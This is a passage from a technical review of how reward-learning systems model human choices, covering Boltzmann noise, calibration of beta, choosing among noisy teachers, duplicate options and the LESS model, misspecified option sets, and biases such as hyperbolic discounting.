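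The learner can also fit a separate $\beta$ for each person or each kind of feedback. If the reward is the same throughout, this identifies the ratios between the $\beta$s, but their common scale still needs a calibration task or a normalisation. Suppose two raters with the same reward compare the same two answers, and one picks the better answer 88% of the time and the other 73%. Their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the more accurate rater's $\beta$ is twice the other's, whatever the difference in reward between the answers. The same reasoning applies to one person who gives both comparisons and demonstrations. But if the raters don't share a reward, even the ratio is not identified, because a rater who cares more about the difference can make the same choices as one who errs less. A low $\beta$ may also mean that the reward lacks a feature the person cares about.

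### Does calibration help?

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on 10-by-10 grids with squares of four colours, where the reward assigned a value to each colour. A simulated person gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops (choosing when to halt the robot). The learner fitted $\beta$ on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. The researchers scored the learned reward by its regret, where 0 means that optimising it does as well as optimising the true reward, and 1 means that it does no better than acting at random.

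When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted values of $\beta$ were off by about 0.05 on average, and the learner did about as well as one that knew the true value. A learner that assumed a $\beta$ of 1 did much worse when the person was very noisy.

Other tests used simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias judged a route mostly by its most intense moment. Optimists overestimated the chance that a move would turn out well, and pessimists underestimated it. Each simulated person made Boltzmann choices based on these distorted values, so no single $\beta$ described them correctly. For demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ reduced regret under the myopic and extremal biases and made no difference under optimism. For comparisons, it helped under myopia, and for emergency stops it helped slightly.

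When the person was both myopic and extremal, the regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$ of 1, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two results are too close to tell apart. Much of the benefit of fitting $\beta$ seems to come from not overestimating it. With myopic demonstrations, raising the default to 5 made the results worse, and lowering it to 0.5 brought them close to those with a fitted $\beta$.

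The researchers then ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they did nothing. They had unlimited time for comparisons. The learner fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Compared with the default, a fitted $\beta$ improved inference from demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) but not detectably from comparisons ($p = 0.34$), where people were already close to optimal. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request ($p = 0.0001$). With only seven people and 35 trials, the study is better evidence that calibration can work with real people than of how much it helps.

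### Why a noise parameter helps against bias

Calibration measures how far a person's choices fall short of the best available, whatever the reason. If she falls short because she is myopic, the fitted $\beta$ drops and the learner gives less weight to each of her choices. This helps when she has made only five choices, because it keeps the learner from becoming confident in the wrong reward so early.

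Fitting $\beta$ still can't correct the direction of a systematic error. Suppose the commuter has a $\beta$ of 2 and overrates the coast road by 0.5. In a calibration task where the motorway is better by 1, she takes it 73% of the time, which gives a fitted $\beta$ of 1. In a task where the coast road is better by 1, she takes it 95% of the time, which gives a fitted $\beta$ of 3. If the motorway is really better by 0.2, she takes the coast road on 65% of mornings, and a learner with any positive $\beta$ will eventually conclude that she prefers it. A lower $\beta$ makes the learner less confident and delays that conclusion, but doesn't change it.

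Ghosal and colleagues looked for a similar dependence on the task in their simulations. The fitted $\beta$ hardly changed from one reward to another for myopic people, but it varied much more for optimists, so a value calibrated on one reward did not transfer well to the next. For the strongest optimism and pessimism, no candidate reward combined with Boltzmann noise came close to reproducing the behaviour. Under extreme myopia, $\beta$ was stable and the fit was close, but the learner still did worse than one with an exact model of the bias. Nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well, so the learner had little basis for choosing between them.

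Sometimes asking for a different kind of feedback avoids the bias entirely. For example, someone who misjudges where her moves will lead gives poor demonstrations, but she can compare two finished routes without predicting anything.

### When demonstrations tell less than comparisons

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high $\beta$ and less informative at low $\beta$, even when $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstration can reveal more because it is a choice from a huge set of options, but a very noisy demonstrator chooses almost at random, and most trajectories in the set reveal little about the reward. For a comparison, the learner can choose two options that differ in exactly the respect it is unsure about, but this requires knowing roughly what to ask. In a small worked example, comparisons lost their advantage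 when the reward might vary in many respects, because most questions then concerned an irrelevant one.

An incorrect $\beta$ can therefore do harm both when the learner chooses a question and when it interprets the answer. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. Assuming 1 for all three did harm mainly by leading the learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In another, the learner assumed 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and misreading the answers mattered more. These results count against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons regardless of who is giving the feedback.

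### Choosing among several teachers

Sometimes a less reliable person is the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) studies teachers who share one reward function but have different, known values of $\beta$. Before each question, the learner calculates which teacher's answer should most reduce the error in its beliefs.

If the learner doesn't yet know which option is better, so that its belief about the gap is broad or centred on zero, it should ask a teacher with a high $\beta$. A noisier teacher can be more informative once the belief is narrow and clearly favours one option, because the remaining uncertainty is about how much better that option is. Suppose the gap is either 1 or 2. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time in one case and 88% in the other, so repeated answers will distinguish them. A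 teacher with a $\beta$ of 10 picks it practically every time in both cases. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about the size of a gap $\Delta$, is

$$I(\Delta) = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. It is largest when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, so the ideal teacher for measuring a gap is right about 92% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues prove that a learner that asks random questions of teachers with positive, finite $\beta$ eventually recovers the true reward weights. The result excludes perfectly rational teachers, because their answers reveal only which option is better. In a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 teachers, with $\beta$ from 0 to 4, choosing the teacher by this calculation beat always asking the most rational teacher, choosing a teacher at random, and always asking a teacher with a $\beta$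 of 1. The learner began with the most reliable teachers and moved to noisier ones as it became more certain.

The size of the gap between two options' values matters when the system has to choose between mixtures of options. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student deciding which conference's papers to read. One conference offers 80% application papers and 20% theory, and the other offers 20% application papers and 80% benchmarks. If application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the first conference is better, averaging 6.6 against 5.6. If application papers are worth only 6, the second conference is better, although the order of the three types is the same. In simulations, a system that chose which professor to ask for feedback earned more than one assigned a professor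 at random.

The professors in that example had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with $\beta = 0.01$ will sometimes be the most informative. This is true in principle, but by the formula above, measuring a gap to within one point would take about 40,000 of her answers. The simulations lasted 1,000 steps, so the advantage probably came mostly from avoiding the two bad advisers.

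Learning from mistakes in this way also requires a known $\beta$. Otherwise an error may come from either a small gap or a careless teacher. The method does not work if teachers make mistakes at a constant rate. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends it by giving each teacher a separate $\beta$ for each category of question, but still assumes that these values are known.

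### Fitting β to real raters

Freedman and colleagues point out that several prominent language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from one teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A single $\beta$ can misrepresent a mixed group badly. If half the raters are perfect and half guess, 75% of their answers are right no matter how much better one option is than the other, whereas under the Boltzmann model errors should disappear as that difference grows.

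Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit a separate $\beta$ for each crowdworker together with the rewards. They fix the scale by giving the rewards a mean of zero and a standard size after every round of fitting. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot show whether most workers answer honestly or invert their answers. Shejole and colleagues start every worker's $\beta$ at 0.8, which favours the solution in which most workers are honest.

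They tested the method on two sets of real comparisons with known correct answers.

| Task | Workers | Comparisons | Accuracy, one $\beta$ for all | Accuracy, one $\beta$ per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older | 4,091 | 250,249 | 79.01% | 79.21% |
| Which passage is harder to read | 624 | 11,763 | 68.04% | 69.59% |

The gains are small. They are tiny on the face dataset, because its creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. The gains became much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of the workers. Some spammers answered at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Fitting a separate $\beta$ for each worker can also reduce accuracy, as it did in simulations with few comparisons and no hostile workers, where there was too little data to estimate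 the extra parameters.

A noise parameter deals well with the bias of the workers who always picked the same side. Their answers are perfectly consistent, but they are unrelated to the reward if the better item appears on either side equally often. The fitted $\beta$ is then close to zero, and the learner ignores their answers. A noise parameter would not remove a bias that most workers shared and that depended on the items themselves, such as a tendency to think that faces with glasses look older. The model would add that bias to the rewards and give the highest $\beta$ to the workers who showed it most reliably.

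*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does not use $\beta$. For each annotator, it estimates a table of probabilities of reporting a preference for one answer, the other or a tie, given which of the three is the true preference. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the reward gap, so there is no reward scale to set, but an annotator's mistakes also give no information about how much better one answer is. The table can capture a personal habit, such as reporting too many ties. The method infers the true preference from the annotators' reports, so it cannot detect an error that nearly all of them make.

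## Which options the person was choosing among

The Boltzmann model divides probability among a set of options, so its prediction for any one option depends on what else the set contains. Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with two equally good routes to a goal, one passing an obstacle on the left and one on the right. The model gives each route a probability of 0.5. If we add two near-copies of the right-hand route, there are four equally good options, and the probability of going left falls to 0.25, even though the left route is as good as before.

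Near-copies work like a bonus. In the denominator of the formula, $n$ copies of an option with reward $r$ contribute

$$n\,e^{\beta r} = e^{\beta\left(r + \frac{\ln n}{\beta}\right)}$$

Under the Boltzmann model, $n$ copies of an option are together chosen as often as a single option whose reward is higher by $\ln n / \beta$, or about 1.1 for three copies at $\beta = 1$. If people don't distinguish the copies, a model that counts them separately overpredicts how often people choose them, and a learner using that model underestimates their reward. Suppose people see only a choice between left and right, and half go each way. A learner that counts one route on the left and three on the right expects only a quarter to go left if all the routes are equally good, so at $\beta = 1$ it concludes that the left route is better by 1.1.

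### The duplicates problem and the attribute rule

The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, soon after Luce published his axiom. In his example, listeners choose between recordings of a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then get a third option, the same symphony under a different conductor. The second Beethoven recording should draw listeners mainly from the first. But under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing Debussy over the first Beethoven recording can't change, so the second has to draw listeners from both in proportion to their existing shares. This became known as the duplicates problem.

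The fault lies in assuming that each option's random disturbance is independent. Three routes on the right then get three chances at a large favourable disturbance, while the left route gets one. But whatever makes one right-hand route attractive on a given day, such as shade, makes its neighbours attractive too.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, proposed a replacement called the attribute rule. It treats each option as a bundle of attributes. The person first picks an attribute, with a probability proportional to its desirability $w$, and then picks among the options that have it:

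$$P(o) = \sum_{x \in X_o} \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{\bar x} w(\bar x)} \cdot \frac{s(x,o)}{\sum_{\bar o} s(x,\bar o)}$$

Here $X_o$ is the set of attributes that option $o$ has, and $s(x,o)$ is the degree to which $o$ has attribute $x$, usually 0 or 1. If the attributes are "goes left" and "goes right" and both are equally desirable, the left route has probability one half however many routes go right, so three right-hand routes get one sixth each. If no two options share an attribute, the rule reduces to Luce's. Gul and colleagues also proved that attribute rules and random utility models cover essentially the same patterns of choice, so a model can solve the duplicates problem and still assume that people maximize a randomly disturbed reward.

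### From attributes to trajectories

To apply the attribute rule, someone has to specify which options share an attribute. This is easy for recordings of Beethoven but hard for the movements of a robot arm, which vary continuously. Bobu and colleagues adapted the rule to trajectories in a model called LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections").

They start by treating a trajectory's whole list of feature values, $f(\xi)$, as its only attribute, with desirability $e^{r(\xi)}$. (The coefficient $\beta$ is absorbed into the reward.) Trajectories with exactly the same features then count as one option and share its probability equally. If $n(\xi)$ trajectories have the same features as $\xi$, then

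$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{n(\xi)}$$

In a continuous space, hardly any two trajectories have identical features, so $n(\xi)$ would almost always be 1 and the formula would be the Boltzmann model again. LESS therefore replaces the count with a total of similarities:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}, \qquad s(\xi,\bar\xi) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(\xi) - f(\bar\xi)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

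The kernel $s$ is largest when two trajectories have the same features and shrinks as their features move apart. The integral measures the density of other trajectories around $\xi$ in feature space. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar.

If the three right-hand routes count as fully alike, each has a density of 3, compared with 1 for the left route, and the left route's probability is $1/(1 + 3 \cdot \tfrac13)$, or 50%. If each right-hand route is half as similar to the other two as to itself, its density is 2, and the left route's probability is $1/(1 + 3 \cdot \tfrac12)$, or 40%. With a finite sample of distinct trajectories, LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model when $\sigma$ is very small, because each trajectory is then similar only to itself, and also when $\sigma$ is very large, because all trajectories are then equally similar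 to one another.

The bandwidth therefore matters a good deal, and Bobu and colleagues choose it automatically from a sample $\Xi_f$ of trajectories:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_{\xi \in \Xi_f} \log \sum_{\bar\xi \in \Xi_f} s(\xi, \bar\xi)$$

This picks the $\sigma$ that makes the sample most probable under the estimated density. As written, the formula has no maximum, because the inner sum includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. Anyone using the formula has to leave that term out or set a lower limit on $\sigma$.

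### How density changes what the learner infers

Suppose there is again one route on the left and three near-copies on the right, and the learner is choosing between two candidate rewards. One reward makes the left route better by 2, and the other makes the right-hand routes better by 2. The learner starts from even odds, $\beta$ is 1, and the person demonstrates one route. The table shows the probability that the learner then gives to the reward favouring the side of the demonstrated route.

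| Route demonstrated | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| The left route | 94% | 88% |
| One of the right-hand routes | 77% | 88% |

If people regard the three routes as one option, the Boltzmann learner infers too little from the right-hand demonstration and too much from the left-hand one. A reward that explains going right by one route also makes the two neighbouring routes attractive, and they take up much of the probability. Going left looks like an especially improbable mistake, because a person who preferred the right would have had three good ways to go there. In general, Boltzmann inference learns too little from demonstrations in dense regions of feature space and too much from those in sparse regions. How crowded a region is may have nothing to do with the person. Bobu and colleagues point out that trajectories that squeeze between two obstacles or push a robot's joints to their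 limits have few neighbours.

### Testing LESS

The most direct evidence that people behave more like LESS comes from a web study by Bobu and colleagues. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check by choosing a route through the obstacle. To measure any preference for one side unrelated to length, they had a control group of 40 choose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw two more routes on the right, and 41% went left. Given the control result, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%.

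The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction ($p < 0.05$) but not from the LESS prediction ($p = 0.4$). However, that test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the $p$-value for the Boltzmann prediction rises to about 0.08. The researchers also set the densities by hand, at one for the left route and three for each right-hand route, so the study tested whether people group similar routes together, not the kernel or its bandwidth. Both models predicted an even split among the three right-hand routes, but people slightly favoured the one that kept closest to the right-hand edge. The study gives some support to the idea of grouping, but it tested only one very simple choice.

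Bobu and colleagues then used a simulation to test how much the choice of model matters for inference. Simulated people demonstrated routes past two objects, and the learner had to infer whether they wanted to stay near each object or away from it. Each simulated person followed either LESS or the Boltzmann model, and the learner assumed one or the other. The simulation included 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each kind of person, covering eight true rewards. For both kinds, the learner gave the true reward a higher probability when it assumed the model the person followed. LESS is therefore no safer a default than the Boltzmann model, and it helps to the extent that people group similar trajectories.

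Two sets of demonstrations from the simulation show the effect of density. In the first, all the demonstrations lay in a dense region, and LESS inferred the true reward with high confidence, while the Boltzmann learner's estimate remained uncertain. In the second, most of the demonstrations avoided both objects and lay in a sparse region, but two passed closer to the lower object and lay in a denser one. LESS split its probability between "avoid both" and "avoid the upper one and ignore the lower one". The Boltzmann learner gave the two exceptions little weight and settled on "avoid both", which was correct. This result was lucky, because the learner would have been just as confident in the wrong answer if the two exceptions had been the ones in the sparse region.

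LESS depends on the features that make options similar, even those that don't affect the reward. People may treat two routes as alike because both go right, even if they don't care which side they walk on. Bobu and colleagues therefore gave simulated people two extra features, a trajectory's average horizontal and vertical position, which affected similarity but not reward, and hid them from the learner. LESS inference still beat Boltzmann inference, but the researchers cautioned that it may have done so only because the simulated people followed LESS. They also noted that if a hidden feature made every option look distinct, people who followed LESS would behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts.

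Researchers can find out which features people use by asking them what looks similar. In *SIRL* (2023), a robot learns its features by showing a person three trajectories and asking which two are most alike. In experiments with simulated people, the robot used those features to learn rewards from comparisons, but the same answers could also be used to build the similarity measure in LESS.

The last test used a real robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another and away from their own bodies in a third. Such an arm could follow too many trajectories to list, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the learner's conclusions varied between samples.

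With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS was steadier than the Boltzmann model for samples of 10, 30 and 100, and the two were indistinguishable at 300 and 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task. In the third task, the methods differed detectably only at 1,000. When the learner pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was steadier with small samples. The researchers suggest that a few of the twelve demonstrations are likely to fall in a sparse region and dominate Boltzmann inference whichever sample the learner draws. If so, the Boltzmann model was steadier because it ignored most of the data. Neither result shows which model was more accurate, since nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

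A learner that can't list every trajectory the person could have chosen can't compute the denominator of the Boltzmann formula exactly. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, compare three common shortcuts: leaving the denominator out, estimating it from a random sample, and replacing it with its largest term. Leaving it out can fail badly. In one of their examples, a robot has to learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically, and every angle scores higher under the "vertical" reward than under the "horizontal" one. Without the denominator to correct for this, a robot that assumes a large $\beta$ always learns "vertical", whatever the person shows it. Sampling becomes accurate as the sample grows, and using the largest term becomes accurate as the person approaches perfect rationality.

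### Near-copies in language-model feedback

Even when all the options are on the screen, a reward model can learn the wrong preference if raters choose among more than two answers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave shorter answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each query contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

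The raters still chose GPT-4 about 70% of the time, but they split those choices among three similar answers. Each of these got roughly 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The Boltzmann model treats all four answers as separate options, so the reward it fits for the GPT-3.5 answer is higher than for each GPT-4 answer, by $\ln(30/23.3) \approx 0.25$. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to the fixed odds that Debreu objected to, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

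Near-copies can also distort rewards learned from pairwise comparisons when raters disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explain that the standard method then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the other answers in the dataset, so an answer gains if the dataset contains extra copies of answers it tends to beat. Their remedy resembles LESS but reweights the data instead of changing the human model. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. When a near-copy is added, it and the original share roughly the weight the original had, and the other weights hardly change.

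Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. Under the weighted method, the rewards stayed roughly the same. They designed the example to show the problem, and they say it isn't evidence of how common near-copies are in real datasets. Adding an option that isn't a copy can also change the result. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third option to a dataset made RLHF switch from the majority's favourite of the original two to the other one.

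### Options the person never considered

LESS changes how the learner counts options, but it still assumes that the learner knows what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the learner doesn't know this. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

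Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely at first, one favouring the flashy packet by 2 and the other favouring the cheap one by 2. If it assumes the shopper could have bought either packet, then at $\beta = 1$ one purchase of the flashy packet raises the probability of the first reward from 50% to 88%. But the flashy packet was her only option, so she would have bought it whatever her reward was. The probability should therefore stay at 50%, even after a hundred such purchases.

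Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by how the learner's assumed option set relates to the person's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the learner's set, because the learner would then know its assumption was wrong.

They tested five classes on small grid worlds containing lava and a goal, with 24 randomly generated pairs of option sets for each class. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her own option set, and the learner interpreted that route using its own set. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a learner that knows the person's real option set, so a negative value means the mistake happened to help.

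| Class | Learner's set | Best option available to | Mean regret | Learner's typical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's set | Both | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Contains the person's set and more | Both | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Overlaps with the person's set | Both | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Contains the person's set and more | Learner's set only | 0.23 | Too low |
| B3 | Overlaps with the person's set | Learner's set only | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

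The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong option set usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Average regret was high only in B3, where the person lacks the best option and the learner also overlooks some options the person has. A few very bad cases raised that average, and the worst of the 24 accounts for half of the total regret.

One of their examples shows how B3 misleads the learner. The person dislikes both lava and long routes but can choose between only two routes, both poor, and she takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner's set contains both routes and some shorter ones with equal lava (class B2), the learner correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long routes. If the set leaves out the route she rejected and contains, besides her choice, only routes that are shorter and cross less lava (class B3), her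 choice is the worst one in it, and the learner wrongly concludes that she likes both lava and long routes.

Random option sets are not very realistic, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, so they added a case based on a recognisable human habit. People tend to hear the word "goal" as the place where a route must end, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended there. The learner assumed, as most designers would without thinking about it, that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best available route was long and crossed lava. The learner inferred from this choice that the person had rejected the safe route, and the resulting regret was 0.67.

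They also proved that a wrong option set does no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from the true set and the assumed one, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. In that case, for every harmful mistake, the reverse mistake helps by the same amount. This explains why the figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites. The result is only weakly reassuring in practice, because designers tend to err in one direction, by assuming that people could have done anything the robot can do.

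### Assuming too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large option set, which makes class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. They consider people who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick and can't make it do what they want. Suppose a user spills three quarters of a cup of coffee, and that is the best she can do. A robot that assumes she could have demonstrated any movement will compare hers with all the ways of spilling less and conclude that she wants the coffee spilled.

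They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that assumes too many options becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few learns nothing. They also conclude that assuming too many options makes the learner overconfident, which contradicts the simulations above, where larger sets tended to make it underconfident. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, so each candidate reward either explains the choice or is ruled out, and extra options can only rule out more rewards. In the Boltzmann model with a finite $\beta$, extra options can raise or lower the learner's confidence. Adding the unnoticed peanuts to the shopper's option set raised it, and adding near-copies of a demonstrated route lowered it.

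Freedman and colleagues' results favour smaller sets more than their advice suggests. If the learner's set lies entirely within the person's, and the person picks her best option, the mistake can only be A1, with an average regret of 0.04. If the learner's set is too large, the mistake is A2 when the person could do the best thing and B2 when she couldn't. The regret of 0.23 in B2 outweighs the gain of 0.04 in A2, which is also well within sampling error. A large set makes more sense when the learner can't be confident that a smaller one would include only options the person really had, because a bad guess could then result in B3.

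It is hard to find a small set of options that is realistic. The robot can't just wait for people to demonstrate their options, because they are trying to show it what they want and seldom demonstrate anything else. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a person with a $\beta$ of 5 and only two possible movements, one much worse than the other, has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead starts from the person's own demonstrations and generates versions that would have been easier to produce: slightly perturbed ones, ones that need fewer joystick commands, and ones that hold the joystick steadier. When the task is to carry a cup of coffee, most of these versions spill more than the person did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

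Ten students tried this with a real robot arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The method estimated their rewards more accurately than one that assumed they could have demonstrated anything and one that used only perturbed versions of their demonstrations. Nobody could demonstrate these tasks properly, and large option sets do worst in such cases. The method also has its own bias. If a user wanted the cup tilted a little, the demonstration would still be more upright than the clumsy alternatives, so the robot would straighten the cup. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) extends the idea by training a reward model to score each demonstration above altered versions of it, so the learner never has to specify the full set of trajectories.

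### Mistaking attention for noise or preference

A learner that sees only a person's choices and assumes the wrong option set can easily mistake the resulting error for a preference or for noise. Suppose the shopper prefers the cheap peanuts and always buys them when she notices them. If she never notices them, she appears to love flashy packaging and to choose very reliably. If she notices them on half her visits, she buys each packet half the time and looks either indifferent or completely random. If she notices them on 70% of visits, the learner infers her preference correctly but attributes the other 30% of her choices to noise, even though she always chose the option she preferred among those she noticed. Fitting $\beta$ to her behaviour would measure how often she notices the cheap packet.

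Economists call the options a person weighs up her consideration set, and some of their models explain choices mainly by what that set contains. In the model in *Consider or Choose?* (2023), a customer forms a consideration set at random, with some sets more likely than others, and then picks any product in it with equal probability. Differences in how often products sell therefore come entirely from which products customers consider, whereas a Boltzmann learner would attribute them entirely to reward. The consideration model also does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it can represent patterns of choice that no Boltzmann model can.

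Estimating both what people prefer and which options they consider requires an assumption about how the two are related. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) lets the options people consider depend on their broad type of preference, but assumes that within a type, those options are unrelated to the strength of a person's preference. Someone who reads more insurance policies because she is unusually afraid of losses would violate that assumption, and the estimates would attribute part of the effect of her fear on her choice to the policies she happened to see.

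## Models of systematic human error

Models of systematic error change the calculation by which a person values the options she considers. A noise parameter only accounts for random mistakes, and a smaller option set only accounts for options she overlooks. A learner given the changed calculation can infer rewards from it in the same way as before.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

When one decision leads to another, the standard calculation is the Bellman update. It computes the value $V(s)$ of a state $s$, which is the most reward a person can expect from there on:

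$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with each step of delay. The values converge if we repeat the update from any initial guess. A rational person then takes the action with the highest total in each state.

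*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents each bias as a change to one part of this formula. For example, Boltzmann noise replaces the maximum over actions with an average that favours better actions.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | A smaller $\gamma$, or only $h$ rounds of the update, so that rewards more than $h$ steps away count for nothing |
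| Illusion of control | $P$ becomes proportional to $P^n$ |
| Optimism or pessimism | $P$ becomes proportional to $P\,e^{\omega(r + \gamma V)}$ |
| Loss aversion | A gain $r$ counts as $\log(1 + r)$ and a loss of the same size as $-c\log(1 + r)$ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $r + \gamma V$ becomes $(r + V)/(1 + kV)$ |

An optimist with $\omega = 1$ who faces an even chance of winning 2 or nothing behaves as if her chance of winning were 88%. Someone with an illusion of control of $n = 2$ treats a 70% chance as 84%. A person with $c = 2$ turns down a bet with an even chance of winning 20 or losing 10. All three may have ordinary rewards and make no random errors.

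### Planning to resist, then giving in

Hyperbolic discounting makes a reward lose value quickly over the first short delay and slowly after that. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, multiply a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1 + kd)$, where $k$ sets how strongly the person discounts. Someone who discounts this way may take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. On day 30, she switches to the \$100. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because one extra day always shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

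Their main example is a walk to a vegetarian café that passes a doughnut shop. Suppose the café is worth 10 to the walker, a doughnut is worth 4, and $k = 1$ per minute. A side street leads to one doughnut shop in two minutes. The main road passes another after three minutes and reaches the café after five.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the main-road shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut from the side street | 4/3 = 1.33 | |
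| Doughnut from the main road | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Café | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

At the start she values the café most, so she takes the main road, intending to walk past the shop. At the door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a person Naive, because she expects her future self to weigh the options as she does now. A Sophisticated person with the same rewards knows she would give in. She expects the main road to end in a doughnut, which is worth 1.00 to her at the start, so she would take a detour that avoids the shop and reaches the café in six minutes (10/7 = 1.43).

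Suppose a Boltzmann learner watches the Naive walker. It assumes $\beta = 1$, ignores walking time, and scores each turning by the best reward it can lead to. It starts with even odds between the true reward and the reverse, in which a doughnut is worth 10 and the café 4. Her choice of the main road favours the true reward by about 2 to 1, since a doughnut lover could equally well have taken the side street. But going into the shop favours the reverse by about 400 to 1, so after one walk the learner assigns the reversed reward a probability of 99.5%. If the learner can fit a reward gap of any size, maximum likelihood ranks the doughnut above the café by as much as the hypothesis space allows, and more walks of the same kind don't change that.

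A learner that knows she is Naive and that $k = 1$ draws the opposite conclusion. She would have gone straight to the side street if the café were worth less than 8, and walked past the door if it were worth more than 12. From one walk, the learner can therefore infer that the café is worth between two and three times as much as a doughnut. If $k$ were 2, the range would be 2.2 to 5 times.

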